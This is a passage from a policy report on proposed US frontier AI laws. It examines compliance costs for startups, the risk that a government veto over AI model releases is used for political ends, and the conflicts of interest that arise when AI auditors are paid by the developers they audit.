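**Investors and open-weight developers** worry most about who could afford to comply. Andreessen Horowitz argues that rules on model development protect large companies from small ones. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, argued during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act that the law should regulate products that use AI, not the underlying models.

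The worry about cost is reasonable. Khan thinks that audits and compulsory testing could add costs for any startup that tries to reach the frontier. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem by requiring IVOs only for developers that spend billions. But spending is a poor measure of danger. A company that found a cheap way to build a very capable model would be exempt, even if it planned to publish the weights. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that company and still exempt most startups.

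Each company's position suits its business fairly well. OpenAI would get one national rule and keep the final decision, while the firms that publish their models' weights want rules for the people who use those weights. The companies' arguments may still be right, but those arguments are a poor guide to what the public needs. In their September letter, ARI and the other groups ask Congress to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards.

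### Political misuse of a veto

A government that can block an unsafe model could also block one for political reasons. It might hold back a chatbot that criticises the president, or delay a launch until the company drops a lawsuit. It could also approve a dangerous model from a firm it favours. China's pass marks for political content show how easily a test for AI models can become censorship.

The American government already has much of this power without a law designed for it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps in 2026 together amount to a licensing regime. The clearest case of the government using this power is the suspension of Anthropic's two models in June. So the realistic alternative to a veto set out in law may be an improvised one, with no published test and no clear way to appeal.

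A law could limit the power as well as grant it. Representative Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act describes several limits on emergency orders:

- A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary can renew a final order only with a fresh finding.
- Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it.
- The developer can demand a fast hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
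- Congress receives every order.

Officials could not use any other federal power to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of an imminent catastrophic risk. But that limit might not have prevented the June suspension, because the commerce secretary based it on the risk from foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could use export law in the same way, so Congress would have to prohibit that use separately.

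The limits also depend on who makes the decision. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time, and the secretary would appoint the new under secretary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with fixed terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. These rules offer only partial protection, since President Trump dismissed one of the commissioners in 2025.

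Refusing approval by default makes political misuse easier, because officials can punish a company by not deciding, without signing an order or giving a reason that a court could examine. This is a strong argument for letting developers ask a court to force a decision. A legal veto would be harder to abuse than the powers the government used in June if developers had that right, the tests were published and officials had to give written reasons. Without these safeguards, it could be worse than those powers, because every new model would need the government's consent.

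### Auditors paid by those they audit

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would both rely on private auditors. An auditor that depends on a company for its income has a reason not to upset it. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts in accounts that Andersen had approved.

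AI auditors could be even more dependent on their customers. If there are only five large customers, an auditor that loses one may lose a fifth of its business or more. Freedman expects competition to produce better auditors, and it might improve their methods. But if developers choose their own auditors, auditors will also compete to please them, and some developers will want an easy pass.

The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this. An IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and would have to report its sources of funding. It would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the IVOs were still independent. In the separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own framework,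 neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, apart from the auditor's pay.

The threat of losing a licence is serious for an auditor that expects its mistakes to come to light, but weaker when the mistakes would only rarely lead to disaster. If a careless audit adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the auditor will probably keep its licence for many years, but it may lose a customer next month if it is strict.

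An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better method. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal levels as legal. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator, which assigned auditors to a random group of factories. These auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. They were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

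Measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI company's safety measures, so nobody should expect the same improvement. Repeating part of an AI audit would also take people with rare skills. But assigning auditors and paying them from a fund requires no new science. Drug companies' fees work similarly, because the law requires them to pay the FDA whether or not it approves their drugs.

The SAFE draft would avoid the payment problem by using government evaluators. They could still grow too close to the company, since they would work beside its staff and might hope for a better-paid job there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its on-site inspectors to another plant within seven years. AI evaluators would probably need to move much sooner. It would also help to make them wait before they could work for a company they had inspected.
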